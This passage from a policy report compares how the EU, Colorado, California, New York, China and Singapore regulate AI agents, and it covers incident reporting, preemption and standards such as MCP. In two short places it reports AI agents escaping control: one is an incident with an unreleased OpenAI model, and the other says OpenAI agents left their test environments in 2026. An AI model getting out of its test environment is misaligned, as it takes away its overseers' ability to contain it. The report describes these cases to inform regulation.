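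The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on both a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. It would be much harder to determine whether an accident was reportable if it involved only an unreleased model.

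The remedies are also designed for products already on the market. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the European market achieves nothing if the model was never there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a company can say it has shut one model down and is using another. He suggests that regulators specify the precautions they could require, such as cutting a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. That would be a real safety requirement for agents, but the AI Office would need authority over the test. Its new powers to enter and search offices cover only premises in the EU, and the biggest American developers do much of their testing in the United States.

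The Commission's reading works best for a model that its developer later sells in Europe, because the sale gives the EU authority over what the developer did with the model beforehand. If a company keeps its most powerful model for its own use, there may never be a sale for a market-access rule to control. The only governments with clear authority over the test are then those where the developer works, which for most leading developers are California and the United States.

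## The US states: Colorado's repeal and the dispute over preemption

The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI but kept them. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that borrowed much of the EU's design, then repealed it on 14 May 2026, before any company had to comply. The repeal looks more like a race to the bottom than the European delay does, because Colorado's officials openly worried about losing business to other states. But they also faced a lawsuit and a hostile federal government. In addition, two larger states, California and New York, adopted AI safety laws while Colorado was retreating from its own.

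### What Colorado repealed and what replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered systems that make, or substantially influence, decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The act required developers (its name for providers) and deployers to take reasonable care to protect Coloradans from foreseeable discrimination. If the attorney general sued a company that had met the act's more specific duties, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care.

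The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers nearly the same decisions but requires much less of companies before they make them.

| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year and after major changes | None |
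| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | None |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Anyone offering a system that interacts with consumers | None |
| Documentation for deployers | Developers, including how they tested for discrimination | Developers, but with no account of testing |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
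| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons and the AI system's part | The decision and the software's part, within 30 days |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado removed most of the duties that would have made a company look for discrimination before anyone complained. The remaining duties mainly help people who have already received an unfavorable decision, and those people will learn less than they would have under the repealed law. If an employer's AI agent rejects a job applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the agent's part in it, but no longer has to give the main reasons.

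*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) treats human review as an addition, although the 2024 act already offered it on appeal. The new law defines it better, requiring the reviewer to have training and the power to overrule the software, and to look at the evidence rather than defer to the software's output.

SB 26-189 narrows some exemptions and widens others. The 2024 act spared most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and impact assessments, and treated banks as compliant if their regulators imposed equivalent rules. The new law drops both exemptions, though lenders can reuse the notices that federal credit law requires. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms remain largely exempt. The two texts suggest that the health-care exemption has become wider. The 2024 act exempted only certain recommendations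 that a health-care provider had to act on, while the new law exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law from nearly everything except the rules on employment decisions. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says instead that this exemption has become narrower.

Goodwin also argues that the new law is "far from a deregulatory measure". The law divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids contracts that shift that liability. Developers and deployers may therefore still test their systems so that they can defend themselves in court, and the risk of a lawsuit could well persuade a large employer to do so. But a victim has to suspect discrimination first and then sue under older laws, and will have less evidence if nobody wrote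 an impact assessment.

### Agents under the two laws

Neither law mentions agents, but both cover an agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Neither treats the Hamburg shop's purchasing agent as making an important decision about a person. SB 26-189 excludes software that only schedules interviews, and software that summarises applications for a person to read but does not score or rank them.

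The 2024 act's broadest duty required providers of nearly any agent that dealt with consumers to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, as EU law does. SB 26-189 has no such duty.

A general assistant falls outside the new law if its terms of use forbid using it for important decisions about people and nobody markets, configures or intends it for that purpose. An employer that sets up the assistant to rank job applicants would presumably lose this exemption and become a deployer. The assistant's developer would still not have to give the employer documentation, much as an EU provider can avoid having to help such a customer by prohibiting high-risk uses.

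Neither law requires a log of everything an agent does, a way to stop it, or human approval before it spends money. So Colorado repealed rules against one kind of harm agents can cause, and it never had rules against most of the others.

### From signature to repeal

When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, he wrote to legislators that it might harm an important industry and that a patchwork of state rules could discourage innovation, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). He signed partly because the act would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it.

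A week later, business groups complained to him in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024) that the act put Colorado "at a unique disadvantage" because Connecticut had failed to pass a matching bill. Legislators in the two states had tried to pass the same text so that companies wouldn't face conflicting rules, and Colorado's bill often followed Connecticut's amendments by a week or two. But Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, reportedly threatened a veto and said "you shouldn't have one state doing it". As with child labour, a state, in this case Connecticut, declined to tighten its law alone. Some companies, including Workday, which sells staff-management software, welcomed Colorado's act and hoped other states would align with it.

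Phil Weiser, the attorney general, had joined Polis and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, in promising revisions. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he asked senators to delay the act by a year and avoid putting the state at a "competitive disadvantage". He also said that impact assessments could be costly for deployers and that enforcing so many duties would be a massive challenge for his office. Rodriguez dropped his amending bill that month because neither side thought it solved the problems, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*.

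A special session in August 2025 also failed to produce a compromise, and legislators postponed the act to 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that officials had by then estimated the act would cost the state itself, which also uses AI, between $2.5 million and $6 million a year. A working group that Polis had set up then spent about six months negotiating a replacement.

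President Trump intervened while the working group was still at work. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. The order could not cancel a state law, but it cited Colorado's as an example of a flawed one. The working group published its unanimous proposal on 17 March 2026.

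In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado, arguing that the act unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's views into their products. The Justice Department joined the suit. Weiser agreed to delay enforcement, and a judge made the agreement binding on 27 April. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law.

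Legislators passed SB 26-189 within two weeks of its introduction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the official record of the bill's first hearing, lists both the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association as supporters. Consumer Reports, a communications workers' union and the state's chamber of commerce wanted changes. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with the first, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

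### Did companies leave?

The most prominent departure was Palantir, a data-analytics company and then Colorado's most valuable listed firm. It moved its headquarters from Denver to a Miami suburb in February 2026. Palantir had listed Colorado's AI law among its business risks in two annual reports, and in the latest it described compliance as potentially "difficult, onerous, and costly", according to The Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy*.

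However, Palantir gave few details about why it moved, and it had faced protests in Denver over its work for the immigration authorities. Polis learned of the move from the public announcement (The Colorado Sun, 2026), so Palantir was not using it to bargain over the law. The new headquarters was at first in a co-working space (Bloomberg, *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move*, 2026), and it was unclear how many of Palantir's Colorado employees would leave.

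Moving its headquarters also does little to help a company avoid the law, because both versions apply to any company "doing business in" Colorado. Employers could have reduced the 2024 act's effect on them by moving jobs to Texas, since they would then have had fewer applicants from Colorado. But few employers would move a workforce to avoid an annual assessment of their hiring software.

Other companies threatened to leave Colorado. Blake Scholl, chief executive of the aircraft maker Boom Supersonic, said "We might leave" and added that Texas and North Carolina would love to have the company (PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026)). He was also unhappy about regulatory delays to the company's projects. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, called such threats "a scare tactic".

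The state's chamber of commerce counted 98 companies that had left Colorado or chosen another state since 2019, 27 of them in 2025. But Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026) says the chamber mainly blames environmental and labour rules, and that California is among the top destinations. A company looking for light regulation would be unlikely to choose California. The state government replied that a tax incentive had attracted 160 companies over the same period. Nobody has shown that the AI law caused more than a few of these moves, if any.

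### What weakened the law

Colorado's officials did fear that the act would drive businesses away. In August 2025 Attorney General Weiser again warned that it could, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). Such a fear can influence legislators even if it is exaggerated. But the act's opponents also had complaints that would have been just as strong if every state had passed the same law. Hospitals and small firms disliked the paperwork, the state faced costs of its own, and Weiser doubted that he could enforce the act.

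Priebe and Riley (2026), in *Colorado's AI Reset*, think that business complaints and the working group determined what Colorado changed, and that federal action mainly affected how fast. The dates support them. Polis had asked for changes 19 months before the federal order, and the working group finished before xAI sued. Polis had also backed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), so he was hardly an unwilling target. Still, the order contained a demand and a threat, and Priebe and Riley point out that Colorado removed the provisions criticised most directly in it, which looks like a response to pressure. The order may also have made the working group's business members less willing to compromise.

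Colorado's new law also involved some imitation. Priebe and Riley compare it to California's privacy rules on automated decisions, whereas a state racing to the bottom would more likely have copied the states that were courting its companies. Rivalry over technology explains Trump's order better than it explains Colorado's actions. Colorado's legislators also remained willing to regulate AI. In the same session they passed bills on chatbots, AI in health care and AI in psychotherapy, which Levi and Ghaemmaghami list as awaiting Polis's signature.

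Colorado would probably have weakened the act even if other states had held firm, so the main cause came from within the state. Competition strengthened the opponents' argument, because they could more easily call Colorado an outlier when Connecticut had not passed its bill.

### California and New York add duties

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for severe risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that this made no sense because the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses.

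A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This last requirement partly covers the models that the EU may be unable to regulate because nobody sells them.

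New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. From 1 January 2027, when Colorado's new law also takes effect, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated the removal of this ban and brought the text close to California's law. The result fits Magnuson's argument that states prefer to copy an established law, and it shows that copying can weaken a stricter proposal.

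Both laws affect agents mainly through the models they run on. Another California law, also in force since January 2026, applies more directly. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This is a liability rule, but it gives companies a reason to supervise their agents.

### Whether a large market protects a strict rule

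A provider will put up with a costly rule if the state's customers are worth more to it than the cost of complying. Suppose an agent earns its provider 50 cents a year per resident, and complying with a state's rule costs $4 million a year however many customers the provider has there. The provider stays in a state if

0.50 × population > 4 million.

Colorado has about 6 million people, so the provider would earn $3 million there and would do better to withdraw. It would earn $10 million in New York, which has about 20 million people, and almost $20 million in California, which has about 39 million, so it would comply in both states.

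Small states can get the same result by acting together. If Connecticut, with about 3.7 million people, had passed the same law as Colorado, and one compliance programme had satisfied both, the two markets together would have been worth about $4.85 million, enough to keep the provider. In this example, Colorado's law becomes unworkable because Connecticut's bill failed, even though the text of Colorado's law hasn't changed.

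The cases fit this explanation only loosely. The larger states kept their laws and Colorado did not, but California's and New York's laws also cost less and cover far fewer companies. A rich developer can easily publish a safety plan, whereas Colorado's act would have required assessments from thousands of ordinary businesses. SB 1047 also failed despite California's large market. A large market makes it expensive for companies to leave, but they can still lobby, and California has more AI companies than any other state.

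California's privacy rules are better evidence that a state's size matters. They require many businesses to assess the risks before using automated systems for decisions about jobs, loans and the like, a requirement close to the one Colorado dropped. Even so, no major provider seems to have withdrawn a product from Colorado, so its legislators were responding to an untested prediction that providers would do so.

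### Preemption as a floor or a ceiling

Congress could end competition among the states by preemption, which means displacing state law with federal law. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, like the federal minimum wage. A federal ceiling stops them from asking for more. Suppose we could score the strictness of a rule from 0 to 10, and one state has a rule of 8 while another has a rule of 2:

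| Federal law | Rule in the strict state | Rule in the lax state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Federal rule of 5, as a floor | 8 | 5 |
| Federal rule of 5, as a ceiling | 5 | 5 |
| Ban on state rules, with no federal rule | 0 | 0 |

A federal floor can only raise standards, but a federal ceiling can raise or lower them overall, depending on what companies were doing before. If companies already followed the strict state's rule everywhere, as the Brussels Effect predicts, people in the lax state had the strict state's level of protection without a law of their own, and the ceiling lowers protection for everybody. This is quite likely for SB 53, because a safety plan published for California is also available to people in Texas.

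The case for one national rule is still good. Agents work across state lines, and small companies can't easily follow fifty laws. A national rule would also remove the fear of being the only strict state, which worried both Lamont and Weiser. Weiser calls state action a "second best strategy" and blames Congress for making it necessary. According to EPIC, he was also among the 40 attorneys general who opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. This is consistent with preferring a federal rule, because the ban would have removed the states' rules without supplying a federal one.

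Under a federal ceiling, a company that wants weaker rules across the country would also have to persuade only Congress. Now it has to persuade many legislatures, and California can keep strict rules even if Colorado weakens its own. A low ceiling would give every state the weak rules that a race to the bottom is supposed to produce, and no state could adopt stricter ones on its own.

### Congress after the 2026 elections

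The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower draft that would bar states for three years from making laws about AI development.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the most exposed to preemption, since they regulate the companies that develop advanced models. Most of Colorado's new law should survive because it mainly concerns how businesses use software, although its documentation duties for developers might not. The distinction between development and use is harder to draw for agents. States might lose the power to make developers build a stop button into an agent but keep the power to make businesses have a person approve its large payments. Three years is also a long time for agents, which hardly any business was using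 three years before the draft appeared.

Later House proposals would set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger laws. This approach has better prospects since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and they take control in January 2027. But President Trump, whose administration wants fewer state rules, could veto a strong federal minimum, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house. A weak federal standard that preempts state laws would struggle to pass the new Congress, so for now the states can probably keep their laws unless a court strikes them down.

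## China and Singapore: early frameworks written for AI agents

The EU and the American states wrote most of their AI laws with other kinds of AI in mind. In 2026 China and Singapore published frameworks specifically for agents. Singapore is a small, open economy that could try to attract AI companies with lax rules, much as some small states attract ship registrations. China has a huge home market and less need to attract companies, but its government wants agents in most of the economy by 2027 and might regulate them lightly to meet that target. Neither framework creates binding duties by itself, though other laws in both countries already apply to agents.

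### China's Implementation Opinions

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Implementation Opinions on AI agents with the state planning agency and the industry ministry on 8 May 2026, eleven days after China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

The agencies define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The word "execution" separates an agent from a chatbot that only answers questions. Read literally, the definition might exclude a program that keeps no memory between tasks, whereas IMDA treats memory as an optional component.

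The Opinions divide decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. An agent must not exceed its authorization. Users keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its decisions, even those it makes alone. The agencies did not specify which decisions belong in which class. It is also unclear how a user can have the final say over a payment the agent has already sent if the user can't get the money back.

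In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator will decide where companies may use agents. They will also apply measures such as filing (registering a product's details with the authorities), testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer companies to assess themselves and platforms to police their own users. The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors, but they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so these probably count as sensitive. A provider should be able to recall an agent easily if it runs on the provider's servers, but would find it very hard to recall one that people have downloaded.

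Much of the document promotes agents. It describes 19 areas of use, from factory scheduling to preparing court files. The CAC presents it as a way to carry out an earlier plan, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), which set targets of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets cover smart devices and similar products as well as agents, so China could meet them even if adoption of agents alone were lower.

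The agencies also want to explore platforms where agents would register a digital identity and information about their developer and any safety certificates. This resembles Hadfield's proposed register of agents. In June 2026 China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) compares the identities that the standard gives agents to ID cards. The government expects the standard to cut costs as well as improve security, so it has a commercial reason to want agents registered.

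### Do the Opinions bind companies?

Sources describe the document's legal force differently. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the government published in English, calls it "guidelines". Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as "high-level opinions". In *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, the lawyer Maggie Meng calls it a policy document but thinks it gives companies clear boundaries and "enforcement bases".

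The text supports the weaker reading. It contains no start date and no fines, and many of its sentences are instructions to officials to study, explore or encourage something. Even the passage on filing and recalls requires regulators to follow existing laws and standards. Wang Xinrui, a Chinese lawyer whose views appear in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the document is meant to guide governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and large platforms in running pilots and tests. A large Chinese platform would be unwise to ignore it, but a customer couldn't sue over a breach.

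The date has also caused confusion. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao dates new measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI to July 2026. The measure on agents may be security guidelines, which a national standards committee issued on 1 July according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. The law firm Morrison Foerster classifies them as practical guidance, not binding regulation.

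Measures on human-like AI services that took effect that month, on 15 July, do bind companies. Five agencies issued them, including the three that issued the Opinions (Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026)). The measures forbid providers to make emotional dependence a goal of the service and require them to warn users who seem to be growing too attached. They don't cover customer service or work assistants that involve no lasting emotional interaction, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Most agents that make bookings, buy things or write code therefore fall outside them.

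ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down the personalised agents in their Doubao and Qwen assistants on the day these measures took effect. ByteDance called this a product adjustment, and an industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested that the agents also weren't making much money. If the rules were the main reason, the companies responded by dropping a product and kept the rest of their business in China.

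Older laws matter more for ordinary agents. The law firm Reed Smith advises that a company offering an agent to outsiders will probably have to file both its algorithm and its generative AI service with regulators. In practice, only companies with a presence in China can file. The maximum fine is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), but regulators can also shut down a service or revoke a business licence. Companies must report security incidents within four hours of detecting them. The EU allows 15 days for most serious incidents, though the two duties cover different events.

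### What Singapore recommends

IMDA addresses its framework to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It has four parts:

- Limit the risk in advance. A deployer should consider how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, and give the agent only the tools and data it needs. An employee shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the employee has.
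- Keep people accountable. Someone should approve sensitive actions, and the deployer should check from time to time that approvers are still paying attention.
- Test and monitor. The deployer should test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and watch for unusual behaviour.
- Inform users. They should know what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they are responsible for themselves.

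IMDA's advice on approval is its most specific. It recommends approval for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and actions that can't be undone, in which it includes payments and messages to other people. Users could also set their own limits. Because people tend to trust a system that has worked well before, IMDA wants requests for approval to be short and clear, without pages of logs.

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act applies when an agent handles customers' details, and requires an organisation to report a serious data breach within three days of judging it serious. Clinics need a licence under the Healthcare Services Act whether a person or an agent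 manages their bookings. Banks must tell the financial regulator about a serious computer failure within an hour of discovering it. Under the Electronic Transactions Act, a contract made by an automated system isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, so a company can't get out of a bad purchase just by blaming its agent.

### Moving a hospital appointment

Suppose a private hospital offers patients an agent that can change bookings and charge a stored card. A patient asks it to move Monday's scan to later in the week. The only free slot is on Friday and requires a deposit. The agent cancels Monday's scan, books Friday's and charges the card. But the patient is seeing a surgeon on Thursday and needed the scan before then.

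In China, the patient clearly authorized a change of date. It is doubtful that this covered a deposit, and the Opinions don't settle whether an agent needs separate permission to pay. The hospital also can't be sure whether its agent counts as sensitive. Healthcare is one of the sectors in which the agencies want mandatory standards, but they also list reservations among the everyday commercial services that agents should handle. If regulators decide that the agent is sensitive, they can require the hospital to file and test it. Otherwise, the hospital can mostly assess it itself. It is also unclear whether the older filing rules apply. Meng thinks they cover only services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, while Reed Smith reads them more broadly.

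Singapore's IMDA warns of nearly the same mistake, saying that wrong medical appointments may affect patients' health. The hospital should have the agent stop before it charges the card. Stopping before it cancels Monday's scan would also be sensible, because another patient may take the slot at once. A short message asking the patient to confirm the Friday appointment and the deposit might well prevent the mistake, but nobody can penalise the hospital merely for leaving it out.

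| Stage | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | File the agent, if the older rules cover it (law); test it, if regulators call it sensitive (policy) | Assess the risks and test the agent (advice) |
| Using the patient's data | Obtain explicit consent (law) | Obtain consent, with some exceptions (law) |
| Cancelling the scan and charging the card | Stay within the patient's authorization (policy) | Get a person's approval first (advice) |
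| After a data breach | Report within four hours (law) | Report within three days, if serious (law) |
| If the agent keeps making mistakes | Recall it, if regulators call it sensitive (policy) | Take it offline (advice) |

A patient harmed by the delay would have trouble winning compensation in China. Meng reports that some providers' terms treat the software as the user's agent in the legal sense, so the user bears the consequences of what it does. China's Supreme People's Court has since adopted a fault-based approach to software. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that harm alone doesn't make the provider liable, but that under the court's official commentary, providers are expected to take more care the more autonomous their products are. Failing to ask before cancelling a scan could then count as fault. A Singaporean court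 might likewise treat IMDA's advice as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done, which would give the voluntary framework some legal force.

### What the two governments are competing on

Chinese officials say they aim to pursue development and security together. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites the 70 percent target but warns of privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and agents that escape control. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It adds that many Chinese experts think American fears of catastrophe are overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions or switch it off. The OpenAI agents that left their test environments in 2026 count against that view, because those environments were meant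 to be this kind of limit.

None of this looks much like competition for companies. The Opinions don't cite any other country's looser rules. A foreign provider needs a presence in China to file its service, so it can't reach the Chinese public by registering in a country with looser rules. A Chinese provider that moved abroad would gain no advantage in the Chinese market. The agencies promise to guide Chinese firms in complying with the laws of the countries where they sell, so the agencies evidently expect those laws to apply.

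Rivalry over technology is more plausible. The agencies want agents to work with Chinese operating systems and open-source chips, and they want to help write international standards. The adoption targets, which are a domestic pressure, may do more to weaken Chinese rules than either kind of competition. The planning agency and the industry ministry are supposed to spread agents through the economy as well as help supervise them, and an official who is behind on a target has a reason to approve a doubtful product.

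Singapore's government advertises trust and clear guidance. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the framework before an international business audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry's announcement, promises guardrails along with "space for innovation" and calls the framework the first comprehensive guide of its kind. It also quotes April Chin of Resaro, who says the framework fills a critical gap, though Resaro tests AI systems and so has reason to welcome advice to test.

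Singapore does compete on cost, but through taxes. Businesses can deduct 400 percent of what they spend on AI, up to S$50,000 (about US$39,600) a year in 2027 and 2028, according to Mayer Brown (2026). At Singapore's 17 percent corporate tax rate, a company that spends the full S$50,000 saves

4 × 50,000 × 17% = S$34,000,

compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. This is generous to a local shop and trivial to OpenAI, so it encourages small businesses to use AI and won't bring many developers to Singapore.

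Singapore can't use lax rules to attract agent companies the way a ship registry attracts shipowners, because registering there doesn't exempt a company from market-access rules such as the AI Act. Much of the harm from careless deployment in Singapore would also fall on its own residents. In the terms of the earlier games, *s* is small and much of *h* falls within Singapore.

A government that makes everything voluntary has no requirements to weaken, but it may be avoiding binding rules because it fears being stricter than its neighbours, as the northern American states did over child labour. Singapore's officials say they are holding off because good practice is still changing. IMDA concedes, for example, that current identity systems struggle with agents that act for several people or create other agents. That is a fair reason to delay technical rules, but it doesn't explain why Singapore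 hasn't required approval before large payments, which it could already do. Nothing in the ministry's announcement suggests that the reason is fear of losing companies.

### Changes since publication

Neither government has loosened its framework. Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, adding advice on agents that work together, agents bought from other companies and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies had commented and that the new case studies involve Google, Tencent, PwC and Workday. These companies could have pushed for weaker advice, yet it became more detailed. However, they had little reason to oppose the framework because it isn't binding.

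There is no clear sign that either government copied the other. Both care about human approval, but IMDA's four levels of human involvement don't match China's three classes of decision. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) describes China's approach as top-down, with the government choosing priority sectors, and Singapore's as bottom-up. Singapore also leads a working group on AI governance for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so its neighbours are the most likely to borrow from its framework.

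Chinese companies have also made their own promises, as the Opinions encouraged them to. In July the country's internet association released a pact on protecting personal data from agents, with Baidu among the companies involved (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In November a government research institute and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader pact. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, including stronger security and user protection, but also faster deployment of agents in industry.

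Binding rules may follow. Wang expects narrow laws aimed at particular risks, which legislators can pass faster than a general law. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. One academic proposal, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require a licence for high-risk AI activities.

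## International standards for AI agents

China's agencies want to help write international standards for agents, and Singapore has already taken a proposal on AI testing to the main standards bodies. A common standard could in principle keep governments from undercutting one another, as the 1988 Basel Accord did for bank capital. But much of the standards work on agents so far concerns how they connect to other software and prove who they act for. Companies have their own reasons to follow such standards, but much less reason to follow one that makes their agents slower or more expensive.

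### A protocol and an approval step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets an agent use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a shop's stock list. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the following year. Suppose 10 companies make agents and 100 services want agents to use them. If every pair needs its own connector, programmers have to write 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each company and each service adapts its software once, which takes 10 + 100 = 110 adaptations. A company that prefers its own format must persuade the 100 services to support it or do without them. This is the same coordination game as in the log formats example, so nobody has to enforce the standard.

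Requiring a person to approve payments is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes wrong and does $200 of damage, half to the customer and half to others, such as a supplier who ships unwanted goods. The expected damage is 20 cents a payment. An employee on $27 an hour who spends 20 seconds checking each payment costs 15 cents. If the check catches every mistake, it saves more than it costs. But the customer bears only 10 cents of the damage and will prefer an agent that skips the check, so a provider that insists on it loses business to one that doesn't.

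The example assumes an attentive employee. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's security specialists, warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. If tired approvers miss half the mistakes, the check prevents 10 cents of damage for 15 cents of labour, and a government would be wrong to require it in that form. The post acknowledges that standards for this problem may not exist yet. Some developers are trying "flight plans", which users approve in advance so the agent interrupts them less often.

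Developers need to follow only some of MCP's rules to stay connected. They lose the connection if they get the message format wrong. The specification also warns against using requests for further input to collect sensitive information such as passwords, but developers who ignore this warning stay connected because their messages still have the right format.

A safety rule can become as binding as the format if services refuse to connect to agents that break it. For example, services could require each agent to present its own credentials, tied to the person or business it works for. If enough services did this, providers would have to comply or lose access. The NIST post favours such credentials and says that existing protocols can support many uses inside companies. Consumer use is harder to address because many people give the agent their passwords. FIDO, an industry group, is working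 on agent credentials tied to users, but the work is at an early stage.

### What the American initiative has published

The US government's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched on 17 February 2026, is mostly about the first kind of rule. Its three lines of work are standards written by industry, open protocols, and research on security and identity. On the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform the industry standards. In the launch announcement, NIST also gives a competitive purpose, "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Countries compete over whose format everybody uses, but that doesn't in itself weaken anyone's safety rules.

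NIST's output on agents, from the initiative and from related programmes, has grown steadily:

- February: NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked companies how they identify agents and what support they saw for MCP.
- October: after the post on consent fatigue came a second one, on the design of identity systems, by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and three colleagues.
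- October: NIST and two US security agencies listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents, as described by Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.
- November: NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which left an update of the agency's incident guidelines for later.
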